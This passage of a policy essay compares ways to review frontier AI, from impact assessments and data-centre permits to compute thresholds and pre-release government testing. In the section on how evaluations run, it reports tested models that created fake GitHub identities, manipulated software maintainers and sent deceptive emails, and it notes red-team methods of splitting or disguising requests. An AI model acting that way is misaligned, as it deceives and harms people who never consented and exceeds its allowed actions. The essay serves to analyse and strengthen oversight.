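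Article 27 does not require the pension authority to wait for the regulator's approval or to compare alternatives, such as hiring more caseworkers. Public participation is optional, since the European Commission's *Recital 96*, an explanatory passage in the Act, says only that deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders". Public authorities must enter a summary of their findings in an EU database, but Article 27 does not require anyone to publish the full assessment. The European version thus keeps the early study of effects but drops or weakens much of the rest of the environmental model.

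The duty does not yet apply. It was due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved it to 2 December 2027, on the ground that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their makers substantially modify them, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they are modified. The first real evidence on how organisations carry out these assessments is therefore at least a year away.

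The same amendments let deployers insert or refer to parts of a data protection impact assessment, an older EU requirement on handling personal data, if it already meets one of the duties. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a coalition of rights groups welcomes the survival of Article 27 but worries that organisations will simply point to their data protection paperwork. That paperwork could miss some harms, because a pension rule can treat disabled people unfairly without misusing their data.

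Interviews in five countries suggest that the worry is reasonable. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, spoke to providers and users of high-risk AI and found that they generally knew about privacy and discrimination risks, but many had not considered risks to other rights. For instance, companies whose software assesses children's reading often did not ask how it might affect the right to education. Many interviewees did not know how to assess such risks systematically.

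### Criticism from within the field

Some of the sharpest criticism of impact assessments has come from people who favour them. Selbst, for example, argues that companies will distort the process because they hold the information and expertise it needs. An honest assessment might give a future plaintiff written proof that the company knew of a danger, so managers who want to avoid liability have a reason to keep it vague. Outside assessors may not help much if they depend on the industry for their income.

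In reply, he concedes that it will be difficult in the short term to get companies to think early and seriously about social effects. But the documents can be useful to policymakers even if companies only partly comply, and over time the routine may help change the industry's culture. He also advises regulators to learn how developers work, so that they can ask for information at points where a project naturally pauses.

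Canada's record gives this reply mixed support. Its departments had no profits to protect and still produced almost no assessments for two years, but the number and quality of assessments then rose. Such gradual learning suits a field with many small, correctable mistakes. It would be less reassuring if one bad release could do irreversible damage before the culture had changed.

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021) that an assessment measures a stand-in for harm, which can diverge from the harm itself. For a hiring algorithm, the measured impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, whereas the harm is that a qualified woman does not get the job. Environmental studies similarly estimate the pollutants in a river but do not usually measure the resulting illness or lost fishing. A company could therefore improve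 its measured results without making the people it affects any better off.

Metcalf and colleagues would keep measurement, but they think affected people and several kinds of expert should help choose the measures and keep checking them against real experience. They also argue that an assessment produces accountability only if it goes to a body that can order changes or provide a remedy. They credit NEPA with giving agencies this power, which is too generous after *Robertson*, because any power to demand changes has to come from another law. Canada's approval rule for level IV systems comes closer to their standard. Article 27 requires only a notice to the regulator, so it falls short unless the regulator can act under another part of the Act.

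The communication scholar Christian Sandvig doubts that assessors can foresee enough of the harms algorithms cause. In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, published by openparliament.ca, he divided these harms into foreseeable and unforeseeable ones and said he feared that the unforeseeable group was "quite large". He noted that many scandals involved results nobody would have wanted, but allowed that an assessment might have made some developers think harder and build something different.

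The Canadian guidance acknowledges that risks are difficult to anticipate fully during development, and it requires departments to review their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. Supporters can add that even a wrong written forecast is useful, because it lets investigators see what the developer missed. But a revised forecast protects people only if someone can still act on it, as a department can by switching off a benefits tool. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released.

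### From one agency's tool to a frontier model

Selbst's conditions apply to frontier developers at least as well as to makers of hiring software. The effects of a new model are uncertain, the developer knows far more about it than outsiders do, and competition gives the company reasons not to investigate those effects too closely. The reasons for requiring an assessment are therefore as strong as they are for hiring software, but the existing forms would be nearly useless.

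Canada's questionnaire asks which administrative decision the system will support and who the clients are. Article 27 requires a description of the process, the frequency of use and the groups affected "in the specific context". The developer of a general-purpose model has no such context to describe. If the developer followed the Canadian instruction for unknown answers, the model would get a low risk score because the developer could not say how people would use it.

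The European approach deals with this by leaving the assessment to each deployer. Hospitals and schools can describe their patients and pupils far better than the model's developer could. But a criminal who uses the model will not file an assessment, and neither a hospital nor a school would study the effects of the same failure across a million organisations that rely on the model. Article 27 also does not cover a developer's use of its own model for research.

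One solution would be for the developer to assess what is common to many uses, such as the model's abilities, its safeguards and the likely kinds of misuse, and for deployers to add facts about their own uses. Article 27 already allows a deployer to build on a provider's assessment, and tiering under NEPA works in much the same way. The developer would still need a list of uses to consider, and somebody would have to decide when that list was long enough.

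A frontier model also has no fixed site. Officials reviewing a proposed dam know which valley to study and which county to consult, but a model trained in one country can serve users in a hundred others within a day. San José could at least look for the people living along its own streets. An assessor of a frontier model would have to choose who speaks for the affected public, perhaps trade unions, hospitals and the volunteers who maintain widely used software, and that choice could influence the findings. Those groups would know things about their own work that a developer does not. Most members of the public have no special knowledge about the danger of a model helping someone to build a biological weapon, but they would still have a claim to be heard because they would bear the risk.

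## The case for reviewing data centres and training runs

The computers that train a frontier model have a fixed site, unlike the model itself. A large data centre needs land, cooling, backup generators and a power supply, and its owner can rarely build one without a permit. Some advocates of early review therefore propose starting with compute, either when a company builds a data centre or when it plans a training run.

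Supporters point out that there are few places to watch. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) argues that frontier training depends on huge, expensive buildings and on a supply chain in which many steps have only one to three companies. Nuclear technology is less concentrated, with between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of equipment under the main export controls. A regulator could focus on the five to ten biggest companies, and Belfield expected frontier training runs to be rare and to take months and a large share of a company's computers.

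Supporters also favour reviewing data centres before construction and training runs before they start, because a plan is cheaper to change than a finished building or model, and because there is no model to steal before training begins.

### What reviews of data centres cover now

In July 2025 the British government approved a 90-megawatt (MW) data centre at Woodlands Park, a former landfill site near Iver in Buckinghamshire. The developer, Greystoke, had appealed after the county council refused permission. The decision letter, *Appeal made by Greystoke Land and Altrad UK Limited* (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, 2025), sets the harm to the landscape against the jobs, the need for data centres around Slough and the lack of other sites. Ministers put that need at about 2,486 MW between 2024 and 2029. Before building, Greystoke would have to survey the site for bats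 and great crested newts, look for archaeological remains, and submit plans for asbestos, dust, noise and drainage.

Ministers wrongly decided not to require an environmental impact assessment. Planning inspectors had relied partly on Greystoke's promises at the screening stage to limit the damage, such as by buying low-carbon energy, but the permission did not make all of them binding. Two campaign groups sued. In January 2026 the government conceded a "serious logical error", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Government concedes judicial review over “serious logical error” in data centre approval*. Greystoke continued to contest the case until April, when it accepted that a contract with the council would have to make the measures binding. In Foxglove's *Government concedes Woodlands data centre case!* (2026), one of the groups called this outcome a precedent, but Greystoke's concession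 does not bind other developers.

The government did not concede that the screening should have covered emissions from running the computers. The permission requires at least 10 percent of the site's "regulated energy" to come from renewable, low-carbon or local sources. In British building rules, that term covers uses such as heating and lighting but normally excludes computers, which use most of a data centre's electricity.

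Most American data centres are private projects on private land, so state and local reviews often matter more than NEPA. Under Minnesota's own environmental policy act, a city fills in a worksheet to decide whether a project needs a full impact statement. In August 2025 the city of Faribault decided that a project by Archer Datacenters did not need one. The company planned up to 500,000 square feet of buildings on 84 acres, according to MPR News' *Data centers in Minnesota* (2026).

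An environmental group challenged the city of Faribault's analysis of a data centre's effects on air quality and noise, its greenhouse gas emissions and its cumulative effects. In June 2026 the Minnesota Court of Appeals found the city's decision arbitrary and unsupported by substantial evidence, and sent it back to the city (Bench & Bar of Minnesota, 2026). According to the challengers, the city's emissions estimate assumed that the data centre would use no more power than a typical warehouse (Horner, 2026).

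In Hermantown, another Minnesota city, officials reviewed 1.8 million square feet of "light industrial development", although internal messages showed that they expected a very large data centre, according to the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy's *Legal updates on MCEA's data center cases*. The city announced that Google was behind the project only after residents sued.

None of these disputes was about what the computers would be used for. The British ministers did not discuss it in their letter, and the objections in Faribault were to physical effects. This is unsurprising under planning and environmental law, but it weakens the claim that existing permits are a ready-made way to review AI. Construction cannot start until officials grant a permit, and they can sometimes refuse one, but the permit process does not provide a city council with staff who can judge whether a future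 model might help someone make a weapon.

### Faster and fewer permits

Some of the permits this approach would rely on are also disappearing. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. In support of that policy, the U.S. Department of Energy named four federal sites for private AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory, in *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*. Leasing federal land would normally count as a federal action under NEPA, so these sites are among the more likely places for a federal study of a data centre.

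The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has proposed letting developers do more construction before they receive air permits, and dropping the federal minimum for public participation in permits for smaller sources of pollution (Harder, 2026, *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers*). The EPA says these changes would speed up construction without weakening environmental protection, but critics expect more pollution and less public input.

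In 2023 the Supreme Court narrowed the range of streams and wetlands that the Clean Water Act protects, which removed the need for many water permits. Willson (2026), in *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping*, describes an analysis of 95 federal documents and permit records from January 2024 to June 2026. It found at least 26 data centres being built in streams and wetlands with streamlined permits, and dozens more with no wetlands permit. Near Canton, Ohio, a resident learned of an Amazon-backed project when construction equipment was already on the site. The only federal permit the project needed had been issued months earlier, with no chance for the public to comment.

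In Britain, ministers can move a project out of local planning and into the national system for major infrastructure. They issued a direction to do this for a Norfolk data centre campus on 4 December 2026 (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, *Data Centre Campus, Longmarsh Green Energy, Norfolk*, 2026). A national body could be better suited than a local one to reviewing AI because it can hire experts more easily, but only if somebody gives it that task.

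### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

Senator Bernie Sanders took the opposite approach in March 2026, when he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres as soon as it became law. A facility under common ownership or control, on one site or on connected sites, counts as an AI data centre if it meets either of two tests:

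- its operators use it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define; or
- it has a capacity or peak load above 20 MW, and its design either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of computers or cools the equipment with liquid.

The second test makes no reference to AI, so a large, liquid-cooled supercomputer built to model the climate would count.

The halt would last until Congress passed one or more further laws and expressly ended it. Those laws would have to ensure that the federal government will "review and approve artificial intelligence products" before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten workers, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". They would also have to prevent job losses from AI and ensure that the wealth it creates is shared. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment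 or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could reject them.

The bill therefore stops construction to press Congress to create a review of products, rather than reviewing data centres or models itself. The review it demands would work like a licence. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) says the bill would slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up". But companies could keep training models in the data centres they already have.

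The bill would also require the energy secretary to publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre. The reports would cover water, energy, emissions, noise, cooling chemicals, wages and finances, but not the models trained or run at each site. The secretary could demand documents and inspect sites to check these reports. If Congress wanted to use data centres to track AI development, it could add the number of chips and the largest training runs to the reports.

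In March, the Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance (PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. After Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, a group of current and incoming House members again called for its passage (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Republican Senator Josh Hawley urged his party to adopt a moratorium before it lost its majority (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026). Much of the public anger is about electricity bills, pollution and noise, so a law that dealt with those complaints could end the pressure for a moratorium without creating any review of AI models.

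### Assessing a training run before it starts

A review of a training run can reveal more about the model than a review of a data centre, because the developer has by then decided roughly what to build. Belfield proposes introducing training-run reviews in steps. Developers would first have to notify the government of a planned frontier run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a "safety case", a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe. Nuclear power plant operators already write these. Eventually a regulator might have to approve each run in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

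A safety case for a training run would describe the abilities the developer expects the model to have, the protection of the weights against theft, and the plan for testing the model during and after training. A reviewer could check the last two fairly well. For instance, a reviewer could compare the protection with the five levels of security for model weights that the research organisation RAND has defined. Belfield judged in 2024 that no company had reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The expected abilities are a forecast, so a reviewer could only ask how the developer made it.

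Belfield thinks the extra work would be small because companies already plan and check such expensive projects. That is plausible if companies only have to submit a notice or a written assessment. Requiring approval could cost far more, since a company might have to leave thousands of chips idle while it waited.

Governments have already tried the first step towards reviewing training runs, which is requiring developers to report them. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, so the notification may come before training ends.

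A duty to notify is of little use if companies can train in secret. Belfield therefore proposes that the largest data centres send auditors anonymised reports on how they use their chips. In one scheme, an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not respond in time, it may be running an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work. Companies that refused to take part could lose access to advanced chips.

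### From megawatts to FLOP

Planners usually know how much power a data centre will draw, and that is enough to estimate the largest training run it could carry out. The calculation is:

time = (total FLOP × power per chip) ÷ (site power × useful FLOP per second per chip)

Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training in 2023 and 2024, draws up to 0.7 kilowatts (kW). The rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that to about 1.4 kW per chip, so a 100 MW site could power about 71,000 chips. Each chip has an advertised peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14, the chips would together perform 2.9 × 10^19 useful operations a second and reach 10^26 FLOP in about 41 days. A 20 MW site would need about 200 days.

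Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra is a reasonable stand-in for a chip installed in 2026. We assume 2.2 kW per chip with everything included, and 10^15 useful FLOP per second, again 40 percent of the peak.

| Site | Days to 10^26 FLOP with the older chip | Days to 10^26 FLOP with the 2026 chip |
|---|---|---|
| 20 MW (the Moratorium Act's size test) | 200 | 130 |
| 90 MW (Woodlands Park) | 45 | 28 |
| 100 MW | 41 | 25 |

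These figures are for a whole site working on one training run without interruption. Most data centres have other customers, so the real time would usually be longer. It could also be shorter, because the chips run up to about twice as fast if the developer trains with less precise numbers.

On these assumptions, Woodlands Park could in four weeks train a model above the threshold in American bills. Nobody has said that Greystoke intends this, and nobody had a reason to ask during the planning process. A 20 MW size test is fairly sensible for that threshold, since a smaller site would need more than four months to reach it even with 2026 chips. The test is too high for the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which a 2 MW site could reach in the same four months.

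Replacing the older chips with the newer ones would increase the site's training capacity by about 60 percent with no change to its power supply. A company might not need a new building permit for that, so a review held only before construction would miss it. The Moratorium Act would at least ban upgrades as well as new construction.

### What a review of compute could miss

The owner of a data centre may rent it to many customers and train or run many models there over its lifetime, but supporters can reasonably reply that a review of the building need not predict these uses. The review could establish who controls a site capable of frontier training and require that owner to report future large runs. It would then mainly be a way to find out about training runs, and most of the examination would still have to happen later.

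Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Six 17 MW sites together have slightly more power than one 100 MW site, yet each falls below the Moratorium Act's size test. Companies have an incentive to stay just under such limits. Harder reports that one permit for VoltaGrid, a gas power developer, allows 49.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, where stricter rules begin at 50. Environmental groups allege that companies divide or limit projects to avoid those rules. The Moratorium Act would count "otherwise connected sites" together, but it is unclear whether a fast data link between two cities is a connection. The Act's other test could also cover small sites, depending on what "at scale" means.

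Belfield concedes that advances in distributed training would greatly weaken the case for these proposals. The best remedy is to attach the duty to the training run and count all the compute it uses, wherever the chips are. Regulators would then depend more on the developer's honesty and on usage reports, because they couldn't tell the size of the run from any single building.

Better training methods create a different problem because they reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If they halve it every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, and a 20 MW site with 2026 chips could train it in about 32 days. The model would be just as dangerous but would fall below the American threshold.

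Belfield proposes raising the threshold over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. This makes sense if the aim is to examine new abilities when they first appear, but it does not help with later models that reproduce those abilities with less compute. If a regulator raised the threshold in line with the fivefold annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI found, the threshold would reach 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP after two years. On the assumption above, that is a hundred times what a developer would then need to reproduce today's model. To catch such reproductions, a regulator would need a second test based on what models can do.

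Data centres also run models after they are trained. If the older chips at the 100 MW site work at a tenth of their training speed when generating text, a model that needs 2 × 10^11 operations for each word or part of a word could produce about 14 million of them a second. At 50 a second for each copy, the site could run nearly 290,000 copies at once. A training threshold would not cover this use, even if the copies were agents doing the developer's own research.

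Reviewing data centres has an advantage over reviewing training runs because it can also cover the computing used to run models. The Moratorium Act covers data centres that run models as well as those that train them, and a power limit restricts both uses. A reviewer who knew a site's capacity could also ask how many agents the company planned to run there and how it would supervise them.

Finally, companies can build abroad. Belfield proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if they have an approved system for regulating frontier AI. This relies on there being few chip suppliers. The Moratorium Act would similarly ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. Since "comparable" refers to all the laws the bill demands, including those on jobs and wealth sharing, the ban would probably cover most American allies at first. It would also leave American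 companies free to rent chips already overseas.

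## The case for safety evaluation without a veto

A data centre's power supply shows roughly how large a model its owner could train, but someone has to test the model to learn whether it can break into a hospital's network. CAISI does this testing for the US government, and the AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, does it for the British government. Neither body can stop a release, and supporters of evaluation without a veto would keep it that way. They want expert testers to examine each frontier model before its public release and report to the developer and the government, leaving the developer to decide what to do.

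OpenAI proposed a compulsory version of this in June 2026, in a blueprint for a federal law. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend ways to reduce their risks, but it could not approve or block their release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed the blueprint clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Many of Khan's criticisms apply to any scheme of this kind.

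### Why supporters would leave the decision to the developer

Few people can test a frontier model well, and Khan notes that the expertise barely exists outside the leading companies. A licensing authority would have to use some of its experts' time on setting legal standards, writing reasons for refusals and defending them in court, while an advisory body could keep nearly all of its experts testing.

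An adviser can also change its methods as soon as the models change. CAISI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the latest agreements with developers as flexible enough to respond rapidly to advances in AI. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the UK institute issued technical guidance on gaps in the testing of frontier models. A US regulator usually has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons before it changes a binding requirement. Khan regards that procedure as a protection against industry influence, so testers who skip it gain speed but lose some of that protection.

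Developers and government testers also have secrets to protect. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which criminals would want. Government testers may draw on classified knowledge about weapons. Developers have more reason to be open with a tester who cannot use the results to refuse permission, and a tester who never has to defend a refusal in court can reveal less about how the tests work.

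Finally, supporters worry about what a president would do with a veto, and events in 2026 give them some grounds. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links the decision in part to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down worldwide, and 18 days passed before the department fully lifted the restrictions. In a protest letter published in Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), five Democratic senators wrote that the department had cited an undisclosed security concern, which turned out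 to be a narrow "jailbreak", or way around the safeguards.

That episode is weaker evidence against a veto than it first appears, because the department stopped the models without any licensing law. The senators had to ask what standard it had applied and how a company could appeal. A statute that set a standard and an appeals process might protect developers from arbitrary orders better than a voluntary scheme does.

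### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation begins with an agreement on which models the testers will see, for how long and under what security, and what they may publish. The developer then supplies one or more versions of the model, usually including one close to the planned product, with its safeguards working. Another may have no safeguards, because a model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it. Testers can compare the two to distinguish what the model can do from how well its safeguards work.

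Testers then measure the model's abilities. In cybersecurity, for example, they might give it a simulated company network and count how many steps of an attack it completes. They repeat each task many times, since a model can fail once and succeed on the next attempt. They also attack the safeguards of the protected version, perhaps by disguising a harmful request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts, and record how much effort it takes to get past them.

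The UK institute's cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 show how much the set-up matters. Some customers already had access to these models, but the method is much the same before a release. The testers connected the models to the internet and switched off key classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. They created fake identities on the software-sharing site GitHub, tried to manipulate people who maintain real software, and sent deceptive emails.

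The institute traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, but its researchers still do not fully understand why the models turned to real targets. Testers set out to measure hacking skill and also found that the models would deceive strangers to complete a task. The tests did not measure how often customers would see this, because customers normally get a model with its classifiers on. They also involved people who had never agreed to take part. The institute is now building network controls and live monitoring to catch such behaviour earlier.

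After the tests, the developer receives a report and can repair flaws, retrain the model, tighten its filters or limit who gets access. It may also ask for another round of testing. In 2025, for instance, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser for its user, and OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day. The developer then decides whether and when to release the model.

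### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI gets access through agreements that either side can decline to renew. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. The agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. They also allow testing in classified facilities, and experts from other agencies can take part. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models.

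NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so their effect depends on who learns the results. The public now learns less, because in June administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the president's new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican Senator Ted Budd raised the matter in a letter to two White House officials, writing that the capacity to evaluate frontier AI would only become more critical (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The centre's next director, Chris Fall, left after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily, as SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports.

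This record weakens the argument that an adviser without a veto stays out of politics. Politicians may have less reason to capture such a body, but they can silence it more easily. A licensing authority that had to keep its reports secret could still refuse a licence, but an advisory body loses much of its influence when it cannot publish.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

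The executive order of June 2026 moved the centre of federal testing away from CAISI. The White House gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to design a voluntary framework in consultation with the Commerce Department. Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, they can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.

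The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, and the public release may be weeks later. In between, the partners can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. This design makes sense for hacking, where the same ability helps attackers and defenders and a head start is valuable. It is less obviously useful for biological weapons, since nobody can protect a whole population in a few weeks. The threshold in the order depends only on "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would not meet it.

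Officials went through the framework with leading companies on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. It was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Most of what outsiders know comes from people close to the talks. According to Nolan, the framework applies to closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but it does not clearly define either phrase. Under the framework, developers should submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies will review them.

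The framework reportedly also limits how the company's own staff can use a model during the review. If so, it partly covers internal deployment, which earlier proposals often missed. But it appears not to cover open-weight models, for which testing before release matters most. And if developers submit only launch-ready models, testers will examine something close to the final product, but only when changing it is most expensive.

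Several critics have objected to the secrecy. ARI, the advocacy group, said that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects more specifically that the NSA's director helps set the threshold and also decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that the work be checked by federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. The government would still make the final decision.

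Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, since developers could train their models to pass and criminals could learn from the questions. But an attacker seems unlikely to gain much from knowing how long a review lasts, which agencies take part or how a company qualifies as a trusted partner.

### Compulsory access under the Secure AI Development Act

U.S. Senator Mark Warner's bill S. 5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would make access compulsory but leave the decision to deploy with the developer. At least 21 days before putting a frontier model on the market, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it, including the weights and the software needed to run it. The agency would then share guidance to inform "voluntary vendor actions". *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding,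 calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime".

Access to the weights would allow much deeper testing than a web connection. The NSA could run the model on its secure machines and retrain it to see what an adversary might get out of a stolen copy. But one agency could then hold the most valuable secrets of every leading developer, which would make it an attractive target. Operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure could test models in a secure facility before release to find out what the models might do to their systems.

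The bill defines a frontier model by whether it can perform, or could be modified to perform, tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. This definition is broader than the cyber threshold in the executive order. A new board at NIST would develop the tests used to apply it. But the duty to share a model begins only when a developer brings it to market, so a company that used a model purely for its own research would apparently have no such duty.

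A developer that failed to give access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. A full year at that minimum would cost $36.5 million, far less than the hundreds of millions it takes to build a leading model. The attorney general would first have to give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. A developer that had already published its weights could not withdraw them, so it would have no real way to comply. King & Spalding also points out that the bill has no rule for tests that are unfinished after 21 days and no way to settle disagreements about results. In July, the firm's lawyers thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended.

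### European duties, with powers to act afterwards

The European Union already imposes duties on developers without requiring a government test or approval before release. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, including attacks on its safeguards. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties, along with the duty to notify the European Commission of the model, give officials information.

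The Commission can use stronger powers if something looks wrong. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand the access needed for the evaluation. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers, so until then the Commission had to negotiate. It reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to the Mythos model only around the beginning of June, after the model's April launch had caused alarm in Brussels, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). A power to order withdrawal gives a developer a stronger reason to listen to testers than anything in the American order, but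 it is of little use once the developer has published the model's weights.

### The September accord and embedded evaluators

The companies have also made promises of their own. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

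- monitoring of a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing; and
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Unlike most pre-release schemes, the accord covers training as well as deployment. But an outside auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring runs as designed without testing whether the model is dangerous.

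An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, could watch how staff use a model internally and raise problems while engineers were still working on it. A tester who arrives 30 days before launch has little chance to do either. But without a law backing the arrangement, the evaluator would stay only as long as the company agreed. And if the company could redact the evaluator's reports, outsiders would find it hard to judge the redactions without seeing what was removed. Khan proposes addressing a similar weakness in companies' transparency reports by filing an unredacted copy with a regulator and naming someone to settle disputes. This would work for an embedded evaluator's reports too.

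### Staff, access and deadlines

OpenAI's blueprint sets a legal deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI misses it for lack of staff or equipment, the developer may release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the requirement would then be weakest when CAISI was busiest. If CAISI had 40 testers and a thorough evaluation took eight of them 30 days, it could test five models at once. If eight companies each wanted to release a model in the same month, three models would be released untested, or all eight would be tested less thoroughly.

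Most of the other schemes have a similar gap, as a comparison of their terms shows.

| Scheme | Must the developer give access? | When? | What if the tests are unfinished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Only as agreed | Before and after release | The developer decides |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Nothing in the order prevents release |
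| S. 5061 | Yes | At least 21 days before release | No rule, so the developer may release |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Yes, once CAISI has the capacity | Before public release, within a legal deadline | The developer may release without penalty |
| EU AI Act | If the Commission requires it | No fixed period | The developer may release, but the Commission can act later |

More money would help, up to a point. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expects the main constraints at that level to be pay for scarce experts and the cost of classified computing, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. Faster hiring rules would not close the pay gap with industry. Recruits would often come from the companies they were to test and might hope to return, so the agency would need conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period before staff could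 move back, neither of which the blueprint mentions.

Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission when CAISI runs late. That seems a good compromise. Two extra weeks would let testers finish most evaluations, and a fixed end date would keep the extension from becoming a veto. Developers would lose some sales, but they would know the longest possible delay in advance.

Even with access, testers need to know what to measure. The blueprint covers AI that speeds up its own development and AI that escapes human control, but the field has no agreed test for either. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the tests with developers, who would also supply some of the measurements and so help decide what counts as dangerous. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' knowledge, but wants published methods, independent checks and a public body with the final say over the tests. Publishing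 methods is hard to combine with the secrecy that supporters value, though a regulator could publish its general method and keep the dangerous questions secret.

Another choice is who should do the testing. OpenAI wants CAISI to certify private assessors as well as test models itself. Khan counts only about five frontier developers and doubts that such a small market needs a new profession of private assessors paid by the companies. Government testers might be quicker to organise and more independent. But CAISI's experience in 2026 is some reason to have outside evaluators whom no administration can order to stop publishing.

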